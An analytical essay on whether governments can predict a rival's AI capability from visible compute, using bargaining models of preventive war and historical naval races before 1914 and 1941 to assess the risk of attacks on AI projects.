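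Models with the same loss can differ in capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov acknowledges that the leading companies' closed models may differ, but OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human programmer would need. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-4 could manage four-minute tasks and GPT-5.2 could manage tasks of about six hours. That is a 90-fold increase between two models with nearly the same loss.

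Scores on the general index of capability rose faster during the same lull. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change in three of four measures. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, so models may have little chance to use the skills they learn through reinforcement learning.

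Some of the rise in capability may come from using more computing power to run models, and a state that had to keep spending more on this would eventually hit a limit. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposing view. If the paper is right, a rival can't count on running costs to slow the next advance.

Military planners would want to know about particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software or designing weapons, which are harder to forecast than a general score. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and began to get groundbreaking results. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't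 know what they will be. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to predict them better than the developer can.

Good test results can also overstate what a model will do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the popular forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. An armed force using a new model would also face messy real-world tasks, so a high test score might come some time before a useful military capability. That delay would give a rival extra warning, though its length is also hard to predict.

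### What a watcher of buildings would have forecast for 2026

Suppose an analyst in late 2025 had only satellite pictures, construction schedules and a scaling law. The power running at OpenAI's Abilene campus was due to rise eightfold between September 2025 and November 2026. If the analyst had somehow obtained OpenAI's loss figures too, the best precedent would have been GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute and had a loss 0.034 lower. On that basis, eight times the compute should have lowered the loss by about 0.03.

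In fact, it fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, according to METR's fitted line. The forecast was also generous because it assumed OpenAI would use every new chip at Abilene for pretraining, but most arrived too late for the models released that year.

A simple projection of test scores would have been much more accurate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025, and the trend since April 2024 was about 15 points a year. Continuing that trend gives a best score of 169 a year later, and the actual best was 174. The five-point error equals about four months of progress at the old rate. But the projection used published results, not information about the buildings, and a secret military project would publish no results.

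People better informed than this analyst also expected too little. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's measurements, found that the length of task models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold, but still considered a slowdown in 2026 and 2027 most likely. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR estimates a factor of about two for Anthropic, with a range of 1.3 to 3, though the acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic had not released.

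That acceleration may have a less dramatic explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and that neither company has sped up again. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. If so, the doubling came from a change of method and need not lead to further acceleration. This explanation doesn't account for the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect.

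### How much warning visible compute gives

A rough calculation shows how the errors combine. An analyst who spots a campus two years before the first model trained there appears should be able to estimate its capacity to within a factor of 1.4, Epoch AI's usual margin. Assume, generously, that the analyst can also guess the share of that capacity going into one training run to within a factor of three. Based on the interval of 5 to 14 months, uncertainty about two years of algorithmic progress adds another factor of about three in either direction. If these errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about five.

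Training compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, so a factor of five equals about 15 months of growth. The analyst would have two years' warning of a model with a given loss, give or take 15 months. The model's abilities would be even less certain, since about half of recent progress may not show up in the loss. No one has demonstrated a method for using compute to predict when a model will gain a specific ability, such as breaking into a rival's military networks.

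Judging capability by computing power can lead to both false alarms and missed threats. A large training run like GPT-4.5's could prompt a warning of a dangerous capability that was not coming. DeepSeek's R1 shows that a strong model can come from a site too small to attract attention. From visible compute, a government could conclude that a state with few chips can't carry out a training run of 10²⁷ operations, but it could not safely conclude that the state was years behind.

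Data centers are probably a better guide to how much AI a state can use than to how good its best model will be. The chips that train a model for a few weeks can run copies of it for years, and the number of copies depends fairly directly on the chips and power available. Satellite pictures would therefore give more useful warning to a rival worried about an economy or army with millions of AI workers than to one worried about a single breakthrough.

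## Why an expected shift in power can lead to an attack

Suppose a government is confident that a rival's AI project will succeed in two years and make the rival much stronger. The government still has no obvious reason to bomb the project, because war would harm both sides and the rival would presumably concede a lot to keep its half-finished campus. An explanation of preventive attacks therefore has to show why the two governments don't make a deal instead.

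### Why states usually prefer a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to states. Let p be the probability that state A would win a war against state B, and let a and b be the war's costs to A and B, as shares of the value of what they are disputing. A should accept any share larger than p − a, and B should accept any division that leaves A less than p + b. The gap between these limits is a + b, so a deal that both should prefer to war exists whenever war has any cost, however unequal their armies are.

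Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the stake. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the argument holds without either assumption. Two states that can't divide a holy city could draw lots for it instead of fighting, with each state's odds the same as its odds of winning a war. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand the city over.

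Fearon gives two reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach the deal. They may have secrets about their own strength and a motive to bluff, so the other side can't believe even a true statement. Japan in 1904, for instance, could hardly have shown Russia how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. Or they may face a commitment problem, because a state will later want to break some of its promises and no court or police force can hold it to them. Fearon traces preventive war to this second problem.

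### Why a rising state's promises may not be enough

If A expects to be much stronger next year, it has strong reason to offer B concessions this year to prevent an attack, even the entire stake. But B also cares about the years after that, when A will be able to take back most of the stake without fighting because B will no longer dare to fight for it. A may sincerely promise not to do this, but it has no way to commit itself to keeping that promise.

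In Fearon's model, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance after the shift, and b is again the cost of war to B. The weight both states give to the next period compared with this one is δ, which lies between 0 and 1. A larger shift makes war more likely, and a higher cost makes it less likely.

War can break out in this model even though each side knows the other's strength and motives and both would rather avoid it. B may attack without expecting an attack from A, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a powerful hold over the oil that Americans needed. A government might likewise attack an AI project without believing that its rival would ever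 use the AI as a weapon, so even a sincere declaration of peaceful intent would not remove the motive.

Fearon's formula has an awkward feature. War costs B a single sum while the prize lasts for ever, so if the states are patient, with δ close to 1, the right-hand side shrinks to almost nothing. Powell instead lets war destroy a fraction d of everything the winner would get. If the states are patient and A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, B attacks when

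Δ(1 − d) > d

A war that would destroy a tenth of the stake is worth fighting to prevent a shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. If the war would destroy a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half, even a change from certain victory to certain defeat is not enough. The scale of destruction should therefore restrain nuclear powers, but the share destroyed is an average over all the ways a war might go, and leaders who expect a raid to stay limited will underestimate it.

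Powell's more general condition is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting, t is the current period, and V is the total value of the stake, now and later. The left-hand side is the rising state's gain in strength over one period. The right-hand side is the value the two states would lose by fighting. A peaceful deal fails when the gain in a single period exceeds that loss, so the speed of a shift matters as well as its size.

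Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemption. A state that keeps negotiating gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden loss of power. Suppose a state would win 60% of the time if it struck first and 40% if its enemy did. By Powell's condition, no deal is safe if war would destroy less than about a sixth of what they are fighting over.

He also describes a motive that doesn't depend on any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer fighting one war to paying indefinitely. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI race could create the same motive for war if keeping up became expensive enough.

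### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, two states dispute a stake worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 for every period that remains, and the winner takes the stake for all of those periods. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.2 in the second period, once its rival's project has succeeded. The rising state makes the offers, so it never gives more than it must to prevent a war.

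If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. To prevent an attack, the rising state can offer at most the whole stake in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, a war would bring the declining state only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the rising state will offer only 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, so it attacks.

| Outcome | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
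|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| The best offer that the rising state would keep | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| A split of 0.7 to 0.3 in both periods | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Both sides would prefer the steady split in the last row to war, but the declining state knows that the rising state would abandon that split in the second period.

Small changes can remove the advantage of attacking. If war reduced the declining state's payoff by 0.2 a period instead of 0.1, attacking and waiting would both be worth exactly 1.0. With the original 0.1 reduction, a declining state that could make the final offer would get 0.3 in the second period, since the rising state could get only 0.7 by fighting, and peace would then be worth 1.3. Powell's general condition requires war to be better for the declining state whoever makes the offers. In this example, its chance of victory would have to drop below 0.1 to meet that condition.

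Adding a third period shows that a slower decline weakens the incentive to attack. If the declining side's chance of victory drops straight from 0.7 to 0.2 and stays there, war now is worth 1.8 to that side and the best peaceful offer is worth 1.2. If the chance drops to 0.45 in the second period and to 0.2 only in the third, the best peaceful offer rises to 1.7. Attacking is still better, but by 0.1 instead of 0.6.

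### How good a warning has to be

So far the project was certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q and that otherwise the balance of power stays as it is. A declining state that waits and turns out to have worried about nothing can still fight with a 0.7 chance of winning in the second period, so its rival has to offer it 0.6. Waiting is then worth

1 + 0.1q + 0.6(1 − q) = 1.6 − 0.5q

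War is still worth 1.2, so in the two-period example it pays only if q is greater than 0.8.

Suppose the declining state has an intelligence service. Before hearing from it, the government puts the project's chance of success, q, at 20%. The service issues a warning for 90% of the projects that will succeed and 30% of those that will not. Of 100 such projects, 20 would succeed and 80 would not, so the service would issue 18 correct warnings and 24 false alarms. A warning therefore raises q from 20% to 18 in 42, or about 43%.

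A government that attacked after every warning would strike 24 harmless projects to stop 18 dangerous ones. The probability q that a flagged project is dangerous is therefore only about 43%, far below the 80% needed for an attack to be worthwhile, even though the service misses few dangerous projects. To reach 80%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to below about 5.6%. Catching every dangerous project without reducing false alarms would raise q only to about 45%. Forecasts based on visible compute, which can be off by a factor of five, are unlikely to be accurate enough.

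The 80% threshold falls the longer the shift would last. If there are n periods and the shift comes after the first, the threshold is 0.8/(n − 1). With three periods it is 40%, so the same 43% warning would justify an attack. With six it is 16%, and the government would attack on its original 20% suspicion, without any warning. This makes belief in a decisive strategic advantage dangerous, because a leader who thinks the winner of an AI race would stay ahead permanently can convince himself to attack a project that will probably fail.

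This arithmetic overstates the benefit of attacking, because war in the two-period example settles the dispute for good. A raid on a data centre might miss the important chips, or the model's files might already be somewhere else. In the example, keeping the old balance of power is worth 0.5 to the declining state in the second period (0.6 instead of 0.1). A raid with an even chance of stopping the project is worth half of that, 0.25, or about 0.11 if the project had only a 43% chance of succeeding without the raid. The attacker still has to subtract the harm from retaliation, which could be enormous if the raid grew into a larger war.

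The rival could also rebuild. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) objects that the standard account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. A country that loses a campus and starts another is gaining power again, and its promises are no more credible than before. The example also leaves out other countries and the options of building faster at home or waiting a few months to reassess.

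### When the rival can hide its work

The example also takes the rival's project as given, with a fixed 20% chance of success. In reality, the rival decides whether to start the project, based partly on what it thinks others can see.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, which governments choose to make, rather than from economic growth. If a government's rivals can plainly see the investment, they can threaten to attack before it shifts the balance of power. The government foresees this and doesn't invest, so there is neither a shift nor a war. If the investment might go unnoticed, the government is tempted to finish it in secret before revealing it. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that it is investing.

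In this model, visibility makes an attack less likely because it allows the threat of one to deter the builder early. AI campuses fit the model only partly. They are easy to see, but their builders expect to profit from them and would lose a great deal by stopping. A rival's threat would have to outweigh those profits and be believable even though the country building the data centre had broken no rule.

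*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) examines the case where a project is known but its progress is hidden. One state already has a new military technology, and its rival is trying to get it and may succeed in any period. The first state attacks only if the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. If the shift in its chance of winning is no larger than what both sides together would lose by fighting, it will not attack even when its rival is certain to succeed. The formula can also take many future periods into account. With the numbers from the worked example, and with each period counting 10% less than the one before, attacking is better for the first state than waiting once the rival has about a 15% chance of success per period.

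The chance that a project will soon succeed usually rises as it advances. A rival state watching the project then does best to put off the harm of war until success is near. If it could see the builder's progress fully, it would attack at the last moment, when success was certain. The builder therefore has good reason to conceal its progress. If the rival can't tell in which of many years the project will succeed, no single moment looks urgent, and the builder may get lucky and finish before the rival attacks.

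A builder's assurances do little to prevent an attack, because every builder would claim that its progress was slow and the watcher therefore ignores such claims. Inspections that the watcher can trust do carry information, but Bas and Coe find that they reassure the watcher only if they show slow progress. Evidence of rapid progress invites an attack, so a builder that is close to success should refuse inspections.

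In the model of Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, the builder also chooses whether to invest in the weapon, and the watcher sees its efforts imperfectly. Much then depends on when the project happens to advance and when the watcher happens to find out. The model can produce surprise successes, crises over suspected progress and possibly mistaken wars even though both sides act rationally. Bas and Coe prove in an appendix that the danger of war disappears once the builder has the weapon, because no further shift in power is coming and the two sides can settle on terms that reflect their new strength.

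Outsiders can see an AI project's construction but not its training, so AI projects resemble the ones in these two papers more than the fully visible investments that a threat can deter. This makes it hard for a government to wait until a rival's project is close to success. If it waited for good evidence, it would probably be too late, so it would have to act while it knew very little, possibly before the chips had arrived.

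The 2012 paper also covers a race in which neither side has the technology yet. In its model, war does not occur if both sides have equally good prospects, so that neither expects to lose ground on average. War becomes possible when one side expects to fall behind, and more likely if that side also expects a war later. Uncertainty about which technology will come next makes an attack less likely. Two countries whose best AI models are a few months apart, and either of which could still win, would have less reason to fight than two countries that agreed on who would win.

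### Whether better intelligence restrains the watcher

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) finds that poor intelligence can make a government more willing to attack. In its model, one state secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb. If it has not built one, it can prove this by opening its facilities, but some rulers would rather suffer an airstrike than lose face that way. The other state receives an intelligence report, knowing how often such reports are right, and decides whether to attack.

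In one numerical example, spies' reports are right 80% of the time, and nine rulers in ten would never open up. These rulers build the bomb 82% of the time, since they have a fair chance of getting away with it. Because the watching state knows this, it should put the chance of a bomb at about 53% even after its spies report that there is none. It attacks 37.5% of the time after such a report, even when the report is correct and the ruler has built nothing.

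When reports are accurate enough, few rulers dare to build. The watching state therefore never attacks after a reassuring report, and it often holds back after an alarming one because it suspects a mistake. The builder is better off too, because it faces less risk of a mistaken attack. Jelnov et al. point out that a builder could even gain by leaking information that improved its enemy's intelligence.

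But the improvement has to be large. While reports remain unreliable, making them somewhat better leads more rulers to build, because the watching state trusts reassuring reports more, so a builder its spies miss is safer than before. Good intelligence also makes rulers less willing to open their facilities, since a ruler with little to fear from a mistaken attack has less reason to accept an inspection. Satellite pictures of AI campuses may remain unreliable, because they show so little of what a model will be able to do.

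Uncertainty can also keep the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future power shifts from past and present capabilities, and concludes that models in which states foresee the shift predict too much war. But learning more about a rival can also make a government more willing to fight. Powell points out that Britain grew readier to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler.

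These findings conflict less than they seem to. Visibility makes an attack less likely when rivals can see a project early enough to stop it with a threat, or clearly enough to tell that it is harmless. It makes an attack more likely when it shows that a project already under way is about to succeed. A builder close to a breakthrough therefore has a strong motive for secrecy, even though secrecy also makes harmless projects look dangerous.

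Governments may also offer a rival concessions to stop a project. In their work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that a state is most likely to agree when its programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is nearly finished, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building.

### How often states attack for this reason

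Wars have rarely begun with a preemptive attack, despite the common fear that two armed and frightened states will each rush to strike first. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), classed only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 as preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and Israel's attack in 1967.

Preventive motives are much more common, so Reiter's count is weak evidence about them. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the political scientist Jack Levy has argued that such motives rarely cause a war by themselves. Fearon reads 1914 the same way. German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength made them more willing to risk a great war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

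Raids are more common than wars. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, though some of these attacks happened during a war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of preventive war over AI to be low in absolute terms.

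The bargaining model could be right about why states attack and still be a poor guide to when they will. Power shifts all the time, and most shifts don't lead to fighting. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance.

Many critics also doubt that leaders reason this way at all, and Fearon concedes part of the point. If leaders bargained rationally, as the theory assumes, diplomatic records should contain cases where an opponent's firm stand made leaders think the opponent was stronger than they had believed. He knew of no clear case, although leaders very often revise their view of how willing an opponent is to fight. He also finds no leaders in July 1914 who thought that the advantage of attacking first alone made peace impossible, even though many of them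 greatly overrated that advantage.

Fearon defends the assumption of rational leaders by arguing that we must know what they would do before we can tell how much error or domestic politics contributes to a war. That is reasonable, but a model built for this purpose is a weak basis for predicting what a particular government will do about a particular data centre. Leaders rely on a few advisers and a rough sense of whether time is on their side, rather than calculating δ and Δ. They also worry about their own positions as well as their country's. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that leaves the country poorer if victory would improve the faction's chances of staying in office.

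## Warships under construction before 1914 and 1941

Before nuclear weapons, the battleship was about the most expensive weapon a state could build, and like an AI campus it was hard to hide while unfinished. Governments usually had to ask a parliament for the money, the hull stood for months on a slipway beside a harbour, and naval officers posted to foreign embassies toured the yards. Naval races therefore give some idea of how real leaders, rather than the calculating states of the bargaining model, behave when they can see that a rival will become stronger.

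A warship's hull was easy to see during construction, but its heavy guns and turrets took longer to make and came from factories inland. Britain's HMS Dreadnought, which gave its name to a new class of battleship, entered service in December 1906, 17 months after the first order for materials. According to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1909), part of the official record of parliamentary debates, the Admiralty had ordered the gun mountings about six months before it first ordered materials.

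### Copenhagen, and the raid on Kiel that never came

In the summer of 1807, peace with Russia left Napoleon free to turn on Denmark, a neutral country with a large fleet. The British government had reports that he meant to take the Danish ships and use them against Britain, so it demanded that the Danes hand them over. When they refused, the British landed an army and bombarded Copenhagen for several nights, killing many civilians. They took apart the ships still on the slipways and sailed home with the fleet. Their fear had some basis, since Napoleon did intend to make Denmark choose a side. But most of the Danish army was in the south, facing the French, and Denmark might well have resisted him. After the attack it joined him and fought Britain until 1814.

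Almost a century later Admiral Sir John Fisher, the new professional head of the Royal Navy, suggested similar action against Germany. At dinner with Edward VII in late 1904 he is supposed to have proposed sending the fleet to Kiel and taking the German ships. The King told him he must be mad. Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, was aghast and assured the prime minister that Fisher meant it.

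Dunley (2015), in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908*, doubts this. He finds no sign in the Admiralty's records of even a brief study of such an attack, and he argues that Fisher wanted the story to reach Berlin and deter Germany from war. Fisher writes in his memoirs that he urged the idea on the King again some years later. That fits Selborne's reading better, but if Fisher had kept up a bluff for years, he might well have continued it in his memoirs.

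German leaders took the threat of a British attack seriously. Newspapers friendly to Fisher were calling for the destruction of the German fleet, and the Kaiser summoned his army and navy chiefs to discuss how to resist an attack. Their only plan was to occupy Denmark at the start of a war and close the entrance to the Baltic. The Kaiser ordered the army to set troops aside for it, over the objections of its chief of staff. Ordinary Germans shared this fear. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) calls the "Copenhagen complex", the dread that British battleships would appear without warning, a regular theme of German popular culture.

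Dunley credits this fear with helping to keep the peace in 1906, when the Kaiser accepted French demands over Morocco partly because his navy was in no condition to fight. But it did not slow German shipbuilding. Britain never said which new ships would bring an attack, so cancelling one would not have made Germany safer. The obvious protection against a second Copenhagen was a fleet that Britain could not destroy without heavy losses.

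### The 1909 naval scare

Germany built its navy to a timetable published in its Fleet Laws, so British planners could usually work out the navy's future size. They could not learn from the laws how fast Germany could build if it chose to hurry.

Commander Philip Dumas, a British naval attaché, toured the German yards in the summer of 1906 and estimated that they could build nine battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, explains that this caused little alarm at first because the supply of guns and turrets limited how fast ships could be finished, and one firm, Krupp, made most of those used in German ships. But Krupp's works at Essen grew by an average of 5.2 acres a year between 1903 and 1908. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence concluded that Germany would soon be able to start eight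 or nine battleships a year, while an Admiralty estimate put Britain's own limit at six.

Germany's capacity to build warships faster did not show that it intended to. Reginald McKenna, by then the minister for the navy, told Parliament that the Admiralty had known of Krupp's expansion since the winter of 1907–8. He said that a larger programme required larger works, and that he had seen no sign at the time that Germany meant to build ahead of schedule.

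In October 1908, a Berlin newspaper reported that two ships of Germany's 1909 programme already had builders, about six months early. The new British attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added that yards were collecting material before the German parliament had voted any money. The Schichau yard at Danzig refused to let him in. It also turned away Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms firm Vickers who collected intelligence for the Admiralty, so in February 1909 he walked out on the ice in front of the yard. From there he saw the beginnings of a large battleship on a slipway that the builders had cleared by launching a cruiser early. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, a metal used in armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year.

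The Admiralty inferred from this that ships begun early would be finished early, perhaps in little more than two years. McKenna gave Parliament the new forecast on 16 March 1909, and Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, answered with a more alarming one. He counted the five German ships begun before the 1908 programme and eight that he believed Germany had laid down in 1908. Another eight in 1909 would make 21, and four more the following April would make 25. The figures below include battle cruisers and come from Hansard and Seligmann.

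| Forecast or count | German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| The usual British assumption before the scare | 13 at most |
| McKenna, if Germany hurried its next four ships | 17 |
| Balfour, if Germany laid down eight ships in 1909 | 21 |
| Balfour, with four more laid down in April 1910 | 25 |
| Ships Germany actually had | 10 |

McKenna asked for four new ships and for the power to order parts for another four if Germany's progress required them. The government could place the second order as late as July and still have the ships finished by March 1912, so it had four months to learn more. The public wanted all eight at once, and "We want eight and we won't wait" became the slogan of the campaign.

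In July the government ordered the second four, but its reasons had changed. According to Hansard's *Shipbuilding naval policy*, McKenna now pointed to Italy and Austria, which had each announced four dreadnoughts, and to Germany, which had laid down eleven large ships in three years while Britain laid down eight. He mentioned only one German ship laid down ahead of its programme. The government built the extra ships without showing that Germany had met the condition set for them.

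The intelligence was accurate. Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, admitted at the end of March that he had promised two contracts early. He said he did this to get a better price, and that if Schichau had started work, it was to avoid laying off its men. Dumas had reported a similar explanation in August 1908, before the scare began. The contracts allowed 36 months from April 1909, and Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1910) gives the official German completion date for both ships as 8 April 1912. One entered service that May and the other in July.

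The British overestimated how fast Germany could build warships. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, not the 24 Balfour had assumed. Krupp and a partner held a monopoly on armour plate and often delivered it late, and the German navy kept changing designs during construction. Seligmann found little evidence in the surviving British papers that the British knew of either problem. The attachés had seen superb factories and assumed that output was equally impressive, much as an analyst today might overrate an AI project by counting its chips. Tirpitz's secrecy added to the error. He had always denied ordering ships ahead of the published schedule, so once the Admiralty knew that he had, it also stopped believing what he said about completion dates.

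No country attacked another over the warships Britain and Germany were building before 1914. Talks on limiting the naval race failed, and Britain won it by building more ships. In 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*.

### Russia's army and railways

By then the German army was more worried about Russia. In the summer of 1914 the tsar approved the Great Programme, a four-year plan to add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. French loans were also paying for railways that would carry Russian troops west, and Russian planners hoped to cut mobilisation time from about 30 days to 18. The outline was public, and in March 1914 the St Petersburg correspondent of a large German newspaper wrote that Russia would be ready for war in 1917.

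The dates mattered because Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly. The army intended to send most of its men against France, win there in about six weeks and then move them east. If the Russians could mobilise in 18 days, they might be deep in eastern Germany while most of the German army was still in France.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, had wanted war for some time. On 8 December 1912, after Britain warned that it would support France, the Kaiser met his military chiefs. According to an admiral's diary in German History in Documents and Images' *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, Moltke called war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half for the navy's sake. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's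 opponents could afford to arm faster.

He returned to the subject in May 1914. Roads to the Great War's *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2021) quotes his remark to the Austrian chief of staff that it was impossible to compete with Russia in numbers. He told Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. By his own account, Jagow rejected the idea. Most German officials still had a low opinion of the Russian army. They expected to beat it in 1914 but feared what it would become by 1917, which made an early war more tempting.

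Historians have argued for sixty years over how much this mattered. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer and his followers made the 1912 meeting central to their case that Germany had planned the war. They also noted that the year and a half Tirpitz had asked for ended in June 1914, the month Germany reopened the Kiel Canal after widening it for dreadnoughts.

The diary is awkward evidence for a plan, because the admiral who wrote it complained that the meeting had almost no results. Moltke wanted war soon but did not propose an ultimatum to bring it about. *German History in Documents and Images* accordingly separates what Moltke wanted from what guided German policy in 1914, and *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg Monarchy's last years, contrasts his wish for war with the views of the Kaiser and the politicians. Lambi writes in *Epilogue Conclusions* that the army,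 at least, saw the crisis of July 1914 as the chance for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg, who had made the decisions, said privately after leaving office that the war had been preventive in a certain sense.

The timing fits Fearon's reading of 1914, in which fear of Russia's growth made German leaders readier to risk a war. Moltke pressed for war for a year and a half, but it came only after the murder of the Austrian archduke created a crisis in which Germany's one firm ally, Austria-Hungary, wanted to fight. The expected shift in power had not been enough to make German leaders start a war without a crisis. By 29 July Moltke was pushing for mobilisation against Russia on the grounds that a delay of even days mattered, so an argument for prevention had become one for preemption.

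No one can say whether the forecast for 1917 was right. Russia mobilised faster in August 1914 than the Germans had expected and still lost badly, and by 1917 the war had destroyed the state that was to carry out the programme.

### The Two-Ocean Navy Act and the oil embargo

President Roosevelt signed the Two-Ocean Navy Act on 19 July 1940, a month after France asked for an armistice. The act authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships, including 18 aircraft carriers and seven battleships, which would enlarge the United States Navy by around 70%. Congress debated the figures in public, so Japan could learn them without spies. The programme was supposed to take five or six years, though many of the ships would be ready well before then.

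Under Japanese naval doctrine, Japan needed at least 70% of American naval strength to win a battle in the western Pacific. Japanese planners expected to have roughly that at the end of 1941, but forecast that the ratio would fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

The Japanese were right about the trend in American naval strength. The carrier Lexington, ordered in September 1940, joined the fleet in February 1943. They could not have predicted the mix of ships as well, because the Americans never finished any of the seven battleships in the Two-Ocean Navy Act and concentrated on carriers and smaller vessels instead. Still, the Japanese had a much easier task than the Admiralty had in 1909. They were forecasting a published programme in a country with enormous industrial capacity, and they didn't have to guess whether its government was secretly speeding up construction.

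For a year the falling ratio did not lead Japan to decide on war with the United States. Japan's leaders planned to expand into South-East Asia, but the navy was reluctant to fight the Americans. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and within days American oil stopped flowing. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the oil stocks would last two years, or a year and a half if there was a war.

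On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to finish preparing for war by late October unless diplomacy produced a settlement first. Nagano told them Japan should hurry because its supplies were shrinking every day and because, by the second half of 1942, American strength would have grown so much that Japan would find it hard to cope.

The oil embargo and the American shipbuilding programme reinforced each other as reasons for Japan to attack. Japan had already put the decision off for a year and could have kept doing so without the embargo. It might also have accepted a temporary deal on oil and reopened the question later if the United States had not been building so many ships. But if it waited, it would be bargaining in 1943 with half its rival's fleet or less and would have to trust American restraint, which is a clear example of the commitment problem. The embargo looks like the more immediate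 cause because it set the date. It was itself a response to Japanese expansion, however, so the power shift alone doesn't explain the war.

On 7 December 1941 the Japanese bombed the finished ships at Pearl Harbor. The yards building the new fleet were on the American mainland, out of reach of any sustained attack. Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and hold on until the Americans tired of fighting. That plan depended on American reluctance to fight, which the attack ended, and the yards went on to deliver the new ships.

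### What separated building from attacking

Ease of attack does not explain which countries struck first. Britain did not attack, though it probably had the best odds of any of these countries when Fisher talked about attacking Kiel. The German fleet was small and close by, and the Germans themselves doubted that they could protect it. Japan attacked the United States even though it could not reach American shipyards and Nagano had told the emperor that he was not certain of winning.

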